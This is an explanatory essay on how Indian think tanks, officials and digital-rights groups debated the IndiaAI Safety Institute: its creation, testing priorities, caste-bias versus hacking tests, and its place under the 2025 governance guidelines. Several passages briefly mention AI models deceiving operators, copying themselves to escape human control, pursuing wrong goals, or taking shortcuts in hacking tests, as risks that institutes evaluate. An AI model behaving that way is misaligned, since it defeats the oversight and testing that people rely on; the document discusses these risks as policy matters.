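# What Indian think tanks and civil society argue about India's AI safety institute

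## The debate of 2024: did India need an AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that gives a government technical expertise on AI risks, usually by testing models and developing ways to measure them. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan and Singapore followed within months. India announced its own, the IndiaAI Safety Institute, in January 2025, after Indian think tanks, digital-rights groups and commentators had spent a year arguing over whether the country needed one. They have since argued about what it should test, whom it should answer to, and whether it should examine the most advanced foreign models itself.

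Much of the 2024 debate was about the power an institute would have. Supporters pictured a body of technical experts, while sceptics feared another office that could delay product launches. A March 2024 advisory from India's IT ministry had given companies some reason to worry.

### The institutes abroad

Rishi Sunak's government launched the British institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 governments, including India's, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk. The summit focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that a state body was needed because most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It added that tests bearing on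 national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

The British institute's three jobs were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and the British plan listed four areas to test. Three were whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether it might escape human control by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The fourth was harm to society, including biased outputs and discrimination, so the plan covered more than catastrophic risks.

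The government wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments moved to connect these bodies. Ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out an ambition to build an international network that would share information about models, build evaluations jointly and do some common monitoring of harms and incidents. India did not sign it, but joined 26 other countries and the EU in a broader ministerial statement on the summit's second day. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists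 ten members, including Kenya but not India.

The early institutes differed in where they were housed and what powers they had. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) compared them in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, written for Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions, so its researchers' arguments are their own. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standard-setting agency. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Britain's institute was part of its science and technology department and had no regulatory powers. Only the EU's AI Office, which acts as the EU's safety institute, had legal powers, which came from the AI Act.

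### The March 2024 advisory

Indian companies had meanwhile faced a different kind of AI oversight. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs India's AI policy, issued an advisory telling online platforms to get government approval before releasing AI tools that were "unreliable" or still being tested. Platforms also had to label these tools with a warning that they might give wrong answers, according to Reuters' *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing 'unreliable' AI tools* (2024).

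A week before the advisory, a minister had attacked Google because its Gemini chatbot said that some people accuse Prime Minister Narendra Modi of policies characterised as fascist. Google responded that Gemini might not always be reliable on current events and politics. Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, retorted that being sorry and unreliable was no exemption from the law. The advisory's key word, "unreliable", appears to echo that exchange. A general election was due that summer, and MeitY also told platforms that their AI tools must not threaten the integrity of the electoral process.

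Amber Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Within three days, Chandrasekhar said that the permission rule applied to large platforms, not startups. He also described the process as an insurance policy for companies that consumers might otherwise sue, The Wire reported. MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission rule but still required immediate compliance with the rest, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout*.

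The government reversed the rule after a fortnight. Karthik Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took this as proof that the government was agile. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, saw more confusion in it. They interviewed seventeen anonymous officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and one official suggested that another agency, not MeitY, was behind the advisory. If that is right, a company could not safely predict the government's next move from MeitY's light-touch language.

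IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. MeitY had nonetheless used one to tell companies to seek permission, with immediate effect. After that, a promise that a new body would only advise was less reassuring.

### The case for an institute

Mohanty and Bharadwaj published their essay on 28 June 2024, five weeks after the Seoul summit. They started from the government's existing commitment to safety, which is the seventh pillar of the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet had approved this national AI programme six days after the advisory, with an initial budget that Mohanty and Sahu put at 10,300 crore rupees ($1.3 billion) over five years. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued that an institute could supply expertise and official backing for the work already under way on Indian safety tools and frameworks.

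Mohanty and Bharadwaj also argued that national testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation, and that the private sector would therefore probably support an institute. They did not explain how, but the March advisory suggests one way. A ministry that cannot measure how a model behaves can do little besides requiring permission or leaving the model alone. With test results, it could write a rule to address a particular failure.

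But evidence can also justify more rules. The British government expected its institute's findings to inform regulation, and an evaluation that finds a real danger gives a government reason to act. So an institute should make regulation better informed, but whether regulation also becomes lighter depends on what the tests find.

Mohanty and Bharadwaj also expected testing capacity to help Indian firms in foreign markets. If institutes in several countries accept compatible methods, a developer might be able to use one set of test results in all of them. They called interoperability a key measure of the network's success. The argument is plausible, but they cited no company that had avoided a repeat test this way, and in June 2024 the oldest institute was less than eight months old.

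Their last reason was diplomatic. India had signed at Bletchley and joined the ministerial statement at Seoul, and they argued that having its own institute would keep it involved in the discussions at the next summit, in France. This was probably their most concrete point at the time, because the new network was to be made up of institutes and India had none. The point now looks weaker, because having an institute was evidently not enough to make India a member of the network by mid-2026. India may not have sought a place, or there may be another reason.

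### The sceptics, and a different kind of institute

Within three months, the forecast of private-sector support looked less certain. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Rudra Chaudhuri (2024), then director of Carnegie India, reported on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society and found opinion split. The essay, which he presented as "a set of loose thoughts", names no one and gives no numbers, so it is good evidence of which arguments people were making but not of how many people held them.

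Supporters told Chaudhuri that an institute built on India's terms could encourage other Global South countries to build their own, so that rich countries would not set global norms alone. They also thought it could provide testing and assessment skills that the government might lack.

Industry representatives and some policymakers, on the other side, asked whether an institute would become one more regulatory bureaucracy in a field already crowded with ministries that had their own views on AI, and whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri wrote that companies feared administrative overreach would turn a novel idea into another office to deal with. He does not mention the March advisory, but it probably helps explain why people took that fear seriously in 2024.

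Chaudhuri traced much of the scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. That belief is mostly wrong. It is true of the EU's AI Office, but Britain's institute had disclaimed regulatory power in its founding document, the American institute's standards were voluntary, and Singapore's institute was a research centre at a university. Chaudhuri's own essay describes the American and Singaporean institutes as concerned with standard-setting and with trust.

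A stronger version of the worry is that a body without legal powers can still shape rules. Some of the experts Chaudhuri heard from expected the network of institutes to set global standards for AI safety, while others expected it to produce norms that national governments would have to consider when writing regulation. A company in India could reasonably suspect that voluntary tests would become conditions of doing business, especially as the advisory had shown how forcefully MeitY could use a non-binding instrument. Answering that suspicion requires a clear account of who may use an institute's findings and for what, and it is not enough to point out that the British institute is not a regulator.

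Chaudhuri proposed that India instead create a physical site, perhaps at a leading technology university or an incubator for social-impact projects, with links to communities already working on AI. It did not need to be called an institute. He argued that India had already found a "third way" in digital policy, between the American and European models, by writing principles such as privacy protection into the code of its public digital systems, and that it could be as inventive here. The site would offer laboratories to people developing uses of AI in agriculture, water or health, and technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there beside Germans and Americans. It would also provide cheap computing power, and researchers could adapt open-source language models to data from India and similar countries. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

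This directly answers the fear of overreach, since a shared laboratory has nothing to enforce. It also answers the complaint about following a Western model, though less completely than it seems to, because Singapore had already put its institute in a university. The emphasis on computing reflected a real grievance. Chaudhuri reports that negotiators in the Global Partnership on AI, an alliance of 29 countries that India had chaired, considered access to computing at least as important as safety, which they saw as the main concern of Britain and the United States.

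Chaudhuri says that the new space would meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley, but he assigns nobody to test models. He does not discuss how evaluators would get access to a company's model or say who would be told about a dangerous result. Some of the testing would also be unsuited to a laboratory open to visitors from everywhere, if the British government was right that national-security tests depend on very sensitive knowledge. The proposed cheap computing overlapped with the IndiaAI Mission, which already planned a pool of at least 10,000 graphics processors. Laboratories and computing would make testing easier to do in India, but they would complement rather than replace an institute of the British kind.

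### An adviser without powers

By October 2024 MeitY was consulting on the design of an institute, and the debate began to shift from whether India should have one to what it could do. Reports at the time described a body that would conduct research and develop voluntary frameworks for industry.

Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a technology-policy think tank in New Delhi, set out such a design in detail in *India's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Sahiba borrowed the British institute's startup-like staffing, the American consortium of more than 280 organisations and Singapore's attention to transparency about AI-generated content. The Indian institute would test systems, set standards and advise policymakers and companies. Sahiba recommended a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central body sets the agenda and universities, startups, large companies, civil society groups and government bodies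 carry out much of the work.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is its call for safety frameworks for specific applications, such as AI in healthcare, finance or logistics. That suits a country where the same model may behave differently across languages and communities. It also departs from the British institute's original purpose, which was to learn what each new model could do before it affected anyone. Sahiba also hoped that India would found the first institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between developed and developing countries, but Kenya now has a place in the network and India does not.

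Not every respondent to MeitY wanted a purely advisory body. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a New Delhi non-profit that works with marginalised communities, submitted its *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) on 4 October. It called for regular schemes through which third parties could test Indian and foreign systems and report on them, and for civil society organisations to hold at least a fifth of the seats in the institute. Its boldest proposal was that every AI innovation have a safety committee, with one outside member drawn from a list kept by the institute, and that nothing be deployed without the committee's clearance. The institute would not grant clearance itself, but companies would still need approval before deployment, which could have reminded them of MeitY's March advisory.

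In *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (2024), Sriya Sridhar, who teaches at a law school in Chennai, approached the question from the opposite side to the industry sceptics. Sridhar did not object to research or shared guidelines, but argued that voluntary standards have the same result as self-regulation, because each company decides whether to follow them and companies do not answer to the public. The contrast was again with the EU's AI Office, which does the same sort of guidance work as other institutes but can also request information from model providers, investigate infringements and apply sanctions.

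Some of Sridhar's evidence is thin. Sridhar cited the rising average cost of data breaches in India as a sign that light-touch regulation had failed, but breaches can become costlier under strict rules too. The point about India's other institutions is much stronger. Britain could leave its institute without powers partly because it had asked existing regulators to apply a set of AI principles in their own sectors. Sridhar argued that India had no regulator pursuing enforcement on AI, and that its data protection law had made the planned Data Protection Board weaker than in earlier drafts. An advisory institute would then be the only guiding body for some time, so its lack of powers would matter more than in Britain.

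Mohanty and Sahu in effect replied in November, writing for Carnegie India. Their interviewees said the state would struggle to implement new AI rules because, among other reasons, it lacked technical expertise, had weak investigative powers and enforced rules inconsistently. Mohanty and Sahu treated expertise and enforcement as separate problems. A safety institute would provide independent expertise, with research, testing, training and international cooperation. For enforcement, the government could either strengthen MeitY or create a new regulator. They expected this division to help separate policymaking from enforcement and protect consumers.

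This is the fullest argument from 2024 for an institute without regulatory powers. Mohanty and Sahu do not stress one advantage of such an institute, which is that companies are more likely to show it an unreleased model if it cannot punish them for what it finds. But their argument requires enforcement as well as advice, and they also recommended self-regulation for the next six to twelve months, with legal powers held in reserve in case evidence of harm emerged. For that period at least, India would have had the advice without much enforcement, which is the situation Sridhar warned about.

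Opinion among those closest to the policy process was nevertheless moving towards the advisory model. After MeitY's consultation, the law firm Ikigai Law brought together more than twenty people from industry, government, embassies, academia, civil society and think tanks. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) records a consensus that, unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute should not have regulatory powers, and that it should support existing regulators with research, guidance on test design, and voluntary standards. Several participants favoured a hub-and-spoke structure. Some warned against adopting Western approaches blindly. The group still considered it essential to join the international network, and proposed avoiding imitation by adapting foreign methods to Indian languages and conditions.

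The roundtable's consensus may not reflect wider opinion. Ikigai Law, which advises technology businesses, chose the guests and names none of them in its account. Sridhar's article shows that informed opinion outside the roundtable was not unanimous. Still, the roundtable suggests that many people who might have resisted an institute had come to accept one, provided it could not give orders.

The government had not said publicly that it accepted the condition. On 20 December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of Parliament, asked whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and how it would select the members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology answered neither question in its reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It confirmed that a consultation on the institute had taken place and called the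 future body a key pillar of AI governance. The rest of the reply covers India's AI rankings, the pillars of the IndiaAI Mission and a list of planned data laboratories.

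## The institute announced in January 2025: which harms should it test for?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, at an event that was mostly about computing power. The government's press release, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), gives much more space to a pool of 18,693 graphics processors and plans for Indian language models than to the institute. Vaishnaw also told reporters that India could host DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on its own servers after security checks, but the release does not identify who would carry them out.

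The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar and uses the hub-and-spoke model that Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue had recommended. Its research was to use Indian datasets and reflect the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity. That wording favours work on deployment harm, meaning harm from AI already in use, such as caste bias, wrongful exclusion from welfare, or failure in Indian languages. Critics have since asked whether the institute is neglecting frontier risk, the danger from what the most capable models can do, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

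The institute was announced in January 2025, though some writers, including Trisha Ray in an essay for the Atlantic Council (2025), date its launch to March 2024. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission that month, but not an institute, and in a December 2024 reply to Parliament the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) mentioned only a consultation on one. The date the institute started work is less clear. In May 2025 IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the mission, described it as established, yet in September Nandi (2025), a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi, still wrote of its "proposed establishment".

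### What the institute inherited

The government had chosen the institute's first eight research projects before it announced the institute. MeitY's December answer to Parliament already lists them:

- IIT Jodhpur: machine unlearning in generative models.
- IIT Roorkee: synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets.
- The National Institute of Technology in Raipur: reducing bias in healthcare systems.
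- IIIT Delhi and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre: tools for assessing a model's fairness.
- Civic Data Labs: ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation.
- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre: Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the risks and transparency of language models.
- IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre: machine learning that preserves privacy.
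- The Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune and a private company: explainable AI for security.

The listed projects are mainly about bias, privacy and auditing. No project title mentions cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, although Track-LLM is broad enough to cover some of these risks.

Machine unlearning, which means making a model forget particular training data, shows why a title can be a poor guide. A developer cannot just delete a record from a trained model, because training spreads its influence across billions of weights. Retraining without the record would work but is expensive, so researchers look for smaller changes to the weights that remove what the model learned from it and leave the rest intact. They must also check that different questions do not bring the information back. Ray describes the Jodhpur project as a way to remove incorrect, corrupted or harmful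 data. The same kind of method can also serve frontier safety. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues (2024) used unlearning to remove knowledge from models that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

A second call for projects opened in December 2024, covering watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported in October that the call had drawn more than 400 proposals and that the government had picked five, bringing the total to thirteen projects. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the original eight as still under way the following March.

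IndiaAI opened a call for partners on 9 May 2025. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" and carry out technical work assigned by the centre. Universities, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply. The call also gives the fullest official mandate from that year: to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write India-specific frameworks, train people, and strengthen "India's preparedness for next-generation AI systems". The last item could cover frontier risk, but IndiaAI did not explain what preparedness would involve.

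### The case for starting with harm in India

Nandi argued for attention to deployment harm by citing harms that had already occurred. Deepfakes of female celebrities had pushed MeitY to act in December 2023, and language models built abroad had given warped or biased answers about India. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre had published a fairness standard in 2023, but Nandi pointed out that India still had no established profession of AI auditors to check such systems. It also lacked agreed audit methods and rules on an auditor's liability. An institute that worked on measurement could help with the methods, but only a legislature or regulator could set the liability rules.

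If Indians are using ChatGPT to write job applications or ask about their legal rights, the institute has to test a foreign frontier model to study deployment harm. The complaint about foreign models therefore matters for the wider dispute, where people often associate deployment harm with Indian systems and frontier risk with American ones.

Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) of the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, disagree with the deployment-first view, but their report *India's AI Gambit* contains the frankest statements of it, made by Indian academics and practitioners they consulted. Jai Asundi, who directs a technology-policy centre in Bengaluru, said that unequal access between cities and villages made it hard to believe AI's benefits would reach everyone. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, an AI ethics researcher, listed India's real risks as biased datasets, misuse of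 surveillance, opaque governance and fragile supply chains, and predicted that existential risk would never be central to the Indian debate.

Some people who play down frontier risk do not want more testing for bias either. Mitesh Khapra, who heads AI4Bharat, an Indian-language AI group at IIT Madras, told the same researchers that people sometimes "over-worry" about bias. He suggested starting with the many applications in which it would not show up. That is sensible for a tool that reads scanned forms, for example, but identifying those applications still requires testing for bias.

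IT for Change, a digital-rights organisation in Bengaluru, has different priorities. Its catalogue of its AI work, *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*, lists no publications about the institute. The closest, a March 2025 submission on MeitY's draft governance report, called for action on generative AI, bias in training and transparency. In November, IT for Change told the ministry that labels on AI-generated content were inadequate and that amending internet rules was no substitute for a comprehensive AI framework.

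Much of IT for Change's work concerns harms that no model test would detect. A policy brief it published in November 2025 describes exploitative wages, workplace surveillance and arbitrary dismissal among the people who label data and correct models' answers. A model could pass every bias test and still depend on such labour. The organisation objects mainly to who owns AI and who profits from it, so a better-designed evaluation would address only a small part of its criticism.

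The Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank also in Bengaluru, is closer to the deployment side, but on different grounds. Its research overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, favours competitive markets and open technologies and promises strategies to "mitigate short-term risks". None of the publications listed there is about the AI safety institute. The closest by title is *State of AI Governance, 2025*, published in February 2026. Takshashila's stated priorities suggest sympathy for testing AI in use, but they are not a position on what the institute should do.

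### Is frontier risk a Western import?

In October 2025 the Social Policy Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, published the most developed version of the charge that India is copying Western priorities. *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (Manjusha, 2025) argues that the European Union can be very cautious because colonial extraction helped pay for its stable economy and institutions. It argues that India has to reduce risks and develop quickly at the same time, and so should prefer "contextual innovation over imported caution".

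Manjusha's alternative borrows the CARE principles, which Indigenous data-rights advocates created in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Applied to AI, they would mean designing systems with Dalit and Adivasi communities, linguistic minorities and women. (Dalits are the castes once called untouchable, and Adivasis are India's tribal peoples.) The reasons for this are technical as well as political. Manjusha cites research by Sambasivan and colleagues, who found that standard measures of algorithmic fairness are based on Western social groups and values. A test built around American racial categories could give a model a perfect score without checking for caste bias at all. Language is another gap. India's 2011 census counted 1,369 mother tongues, but outside the 22 languages listed in the constitution, only ten have even basic language technology.

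This is a good argument about how to design a bias test, but it does little to show that frontier risk is a foreign preoccupation. Manjusha never mentions the institute. The paper criticizes the EU's AI Act, whose high-risk category, as Manjusha describes it, includes hiring decisions and biometric identification. Those are deployment harms, and Manjusha also raises concerns about some of them, especially facial recognition by Indian police. Manjusha calls the threats from frontier models "far more serious" than those from today's AI agents and gives chemical weapons and evasion of human control as examples.

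Rudra Chaudhuri's remarks of December 2025 have a similar limit. *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025) is a news agency report, carried by The Tribune, of an interview with the Carnegie India director, whose 2024 essay had described the doubts about an institute. "Fear-driven regulation" is the agency's paraphrase. In the quoted passages, Chaudhuri contrasts American and Chinese discussions of superintelligence with India's interest in farmers, patients and students, and says he does not think the government wants to regulate AI while innovation is still developing. He was mainly describing the government's outlook, and he was talking about regulation, whereas an institute without legal powers could test for frontier risk without imposing rules on anyone.

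Chaudhuri said that 16 million Indian farmers were getting AI guidance on crops in 19 or 20 languages, which also makes a case for testing. Ray had already used a similar system to illustrate a safety problem. Developers usually train a forecasting model to be accurate on average, so it may do badly in extreme conditions, and a farmer may lose more from a confident wrong forecast than from a tentative right one. With so many farmers getting this advice, the institute would want to know how often it is wrong in a drought, in each language, and whether it sounds just as certain when it is wrong.

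ORF's own writing also mixes Indian and Western priorities. In *India's AI Imperative*, a January 2025 collection edited by Nandi, Chandola and Sarma (2025), Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase wrote that India stresses development and inclusion while the superpowers seek control. But they also recommended American and European legal frameworks as possible templates. The same book has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

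The charge of copying is fair when it concerns the content of tests, because a borrowed fairness test may not measure caste, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a category of danger. Even a faithful copy of the British institute's original plan would have covered bias as well as weapons.

### The security case

The Strategic Foresight Group wrote and published *India's AI Gambit* in January 2026. The report is often misattributed to NatStrat, a New Delhi centre for strategic studies whose convenor, Pankaj Saran, wrote the foreword. In it, Waslekar and colleagues argue that India is more exposed than most countries to some frontier risks because foreign-sponsored terrorists have attacked it repeatedly, its cities are dense, its borders are porous, and its rural health services are thin. If AI made it cheaper to design a pathogen, they write, an attacker would no longer need to smuggle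 people and weapons into the country.

They overstate this. Someone with a design still has to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it, and they give no names or figures for the "recent experiments in the West" they mention. But a government can test how much practical help a model gives, so the uncertainty is a reason to test. The argument also starts from India's own experience of terrorism, which makes biological terrorism hard to dismiss as a Western worry.

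Their second reason is that if a few foreign companies or governments control the most powerful models, they could cut India off in a crisis. This dependence is a real strategic problem, but safety testing would not solve it. Testing would show which capabilities India lacked, but keeping access would take contracts, diplomacy or Indian models.

Waslekar and colleagues also reply to the view that humanity will learn to manage AI as it managed nuclear energy. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras, had told them that the nuclear threat is still there, "But we are still there, too!" They answer that safety systems fail, as they did at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. People learned from each of those accidents, but Waslekar and colleagues think there would be no time to learn after a loss of control over AI, so they want prevention.

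They point to South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to show that concern about extreme risk is not confined to rich Western countries. The Korean example is weaker than they suggest. They cite an article of South Korea's AI law on assessing "high-impact" systems, but that term covers uses such as healthcare and hiring, so the provision is mostly about deployment harm. The Brazilian example supports their point better, because they describe bills there that rank everyday and frontier risks in one scheme.

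They acknowledge the institute's progress on bias, misinformation and watermarking, but complain that India has no institution equipped to study models that pursue the wrong goals, acquire unexpected abilities or improve themselves. They also note that the institute has no single physical base and relies on partners to share its costs.

Most of what they propose falls outside the institute. They want an AI Security and Foresight Unit in the National Security Council, and a mandatory national-security report for every AI system developed in India or imported. The reporting requirement is far too broad, since it would cover a crop-advice chatbot as well as a frontier model. They would also class as "totally unacceptable" any system capable of deception, self-replication or helping to make chemical or biological weapons. They do not explain where India would find people who could test for those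 abilities, which the rule would require.

### A caste-bias test beside a hacking test

Looking at what each kind of test requires makes it easier to judge whether the two agendas compete. Nilesh Christopher's *OpenAI Is Huge in India. Its Models Are Steeped in Caste Bias*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2025, reported a test of GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model. The model had to fill the gap in each of 105 English sentences with "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the priestly caste at the top of the traditional order. Each sentence drew on a stereotype, for instance about learning or cleaning sewers. GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of the 105, or 76%. A model choosing at random would average about 52 stereotyped answers.

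The result is striking, but it shows only what GPT-5 associates with caste when it has to pick a word in English. It does not show whether the model would rank a Dalit applicant's CV lower. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended test. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about Indian life events such as weddings, and compared the characters' caste and religion with those of the actual population. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict, even when the prompts encouraged diversity.

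One hacking test is *Cybench* by Zhang and colleagues (2024), a public benchmark of forty tasks from four security competitions. The tester gives the model a Linux machine and a target with a planted weakness. The model types commands, reads the output and tries again until it finds a hidden string of text or runs out of attempts. Cybench is now too easy for the best models, and testers also use simulated company networks, but the basic method is the same.

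The two tests need different specialists. For caste, the institute would need people who know how surnames, occupations and food indicate caste in many languages, and who can tell a stereotype from a statement of fact. Hacking tests need security engineers who can build a realistic target, isolate it from the internet and read the logs to see whether the model solved the task or found a shortcut. An engineer who can audit a network would rarely be the right person to write Tamil test sentences, so the two kinds of test would not compete for the same experts. Both could use the same statisticians and testing software. Christopher's caste test ran on Inspect, an open-source program the British institute built for its own evaluations.

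The tests differ more in the access they require. Anyone with an account can test a commercial model for caste bias, and should use the version that the public uses. To find the limits of a model's hacking ability, a tester needs a version that does not refuse, preferably before release, and only the developer can provide that. Access can also be difficult when testing deployed systems. To learn whether an AI system wrongly removes people from a welfare list, the institute would need the system, its records and the cooperation of the department that runs it.

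Computing would be a minor cost for both kinds of test. The 105 caste prompts cost almost nothing to run. If each of the 7,200 stories ran to 500 words, generating them at GPT-4 Turbo's list price would have cost about $150. Hacking tests use far more computing, because the model rereads a growing record of its work at every step. Ten attempts at each of forty tasks, at a million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, would come to 400 million tokens, or $2,000 at $5 per million. For open models, the institute could use the mission's own processors, which cost under 100 rupees an hour each after subsidy, according to the January release. Running eight of them for a week would cost less than 135,000 rupees, roughly $1,550. These estimates are rough, and salaries would cost far more, but the computing costs are tiny beside the mission's budget of more than 100 billion rupees.

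The agendas therefore compete mainly for salaries and the attention of a small central team. The January release gives the institute no separate budget, so nobody outside government can say how scarce these resources are. The hub-and-spoke model should help with deployment harm, since a university in Chennai can test AI systems in Tamil while one in Patna tests them in Maithili. It suits hacking and weapons tests less well, because sensitive methods could leak from each additional cell. The caste tests can start without a small secure team at the centre, but the hacking and weapons tests probably need one, which the 2025 call for partners did not describe.

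## The governance guidelines of 2025: whom should the institute answer to?

MeitY settled the institute's place in government between a draft report on AI governance in January 2025 and the final India AI Governance Guidelines that November. The guidelines are largely voluntary. They make the institute a technical adviser and leave enforcement to ministries and to regulators such as the central bank. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in New Delhi, objected that the new bodies had no clear power to stop a harmful system, particularly one the government was running.

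### From the draft to the final text

MeitY published the draft guidelines on 6 January 2025, more than three weeks before Vaishnaw announced the institute. They proposed an inter-ministerial committee to coordinate policy and a Technical Secretariat, housed in MeitY, to supply expertise. The Internet Governance Project's *India’s Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) lists the secretariat's tasks as identifying gaps, developing metrics for accountability and creating a database of AI incidents. The drafters advised against making either body a statutory authority at that stage, because the decision needed more study of gaps and unintended outcomes.

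The draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. In July MeitY appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to write the final version. Five of its eleven members held posts at MeitY or IndiaAI. Another member was Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the 2024 Carnegie India essay in favour of an institute. No digital-rights group had a seat.

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released on 5 November, dropped the Technical Secretariat and recommended three bodies:

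- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across government, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines for holding companies to account. Ministries and regulators would sit on it, with the government's Principal Scientific Adviser in the chair.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and foreign policy developments. Its members would be specialists in fields such as engineering, law and national security.
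- The AI safety institute would test systems, assess risks, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network. It would also explain to companies how existing laws apply to AI.

The institute would send its risk assessments to the other two bodies. Its listed functions do not include demanding access to a system or ordering changes to one, and it has no stated duty to publish what it finds.

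When MeitY created the first two bodies in April 2026, it kept more control than the guidelines had suggested. The governance group became the AI Governance and Economic Group. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists the IT minister as chairperson, the junior IT minister as vice-chairperson and the Principal Scientific Adviser as an ordinary member, but none of the regulators the guidelines had proposed. MeitY's top civil servant heads the expert committee, whose other members include two professors, one of them Ravindran, and representatives of three technology-industry bodies (MeitY, 2026). Neither list includes anyone from the institute or from civil society. A warning from the institute would therefore go from one part of MeitY to two committees that MeitY leads.

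### Innovation over restraint

The guidelines are based on seven principles, or "sutras", adapted from a Reserve Bank of India committee's report on AI in finance. The most disputed, "innovation over restraint", holds that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

Taken literally, this principle is a tie-breaker. It does not apply when a regulator has good evidence that a system will hurt people, because other things are then not equal. The Internet Freedom Foundation reads it as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. In practice the two readings are close, because there is often little evidence about how a new system fails until someone uses it. The guidelines also tell regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they are necessary, which is roughly the opposite of MeitY's advisory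 of March 2024.

The foundation goes a little too far, though, when it says the framework corrects harms instead of preventing them. Under the guidelines, regulators should prioritise threats to life, livelihood or well-being as well as existing harm, and systems should be tested to ensure that they do not discriminate. Regulators could cite the text to justify acting early, but it does not oblige them to do so.

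Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, has rejected the charge that the guidelines are permissive. According to ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, he said they take a risk-based, proportional approach and do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. The guidelines do recommend human oversight in sensitive sectors and extra safeguards for high-risk uses. But they are voluntary and cannot prohibit a deployment, so any restriction has to come from a law.

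### What the digital-rights groups wanted

In its summary of its submission on the draft guidelines, the Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) called for legislation requiring external audits and assessments of an algorithm's impact. It wanted a separate high-risk category for systems used in policing and welfare. It also argued that India's existing laws assume a human decision-maker and often miss problems such as proxy discrimination, in which a system treats people differently based on data that stands in for caste or religion.

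Its response to the final guidelines, *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, which The Wire republished in November 2025, welcomes the three bodies as a way to build state capacity. But it objects that all three fall administratively under MeitY and have no independent statutory mandate, guaranteed resources or clear powers to halt or modify harmful deployments. The design also reserves no seats for civil society or affected communities.

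The complaint about MeitY's influence was slightly premature, because the November 2025 plan still had the Principal Scientific Adviser, who is not a MeitY official, leading the governance group. It became accurate with the appointments of April 2026.

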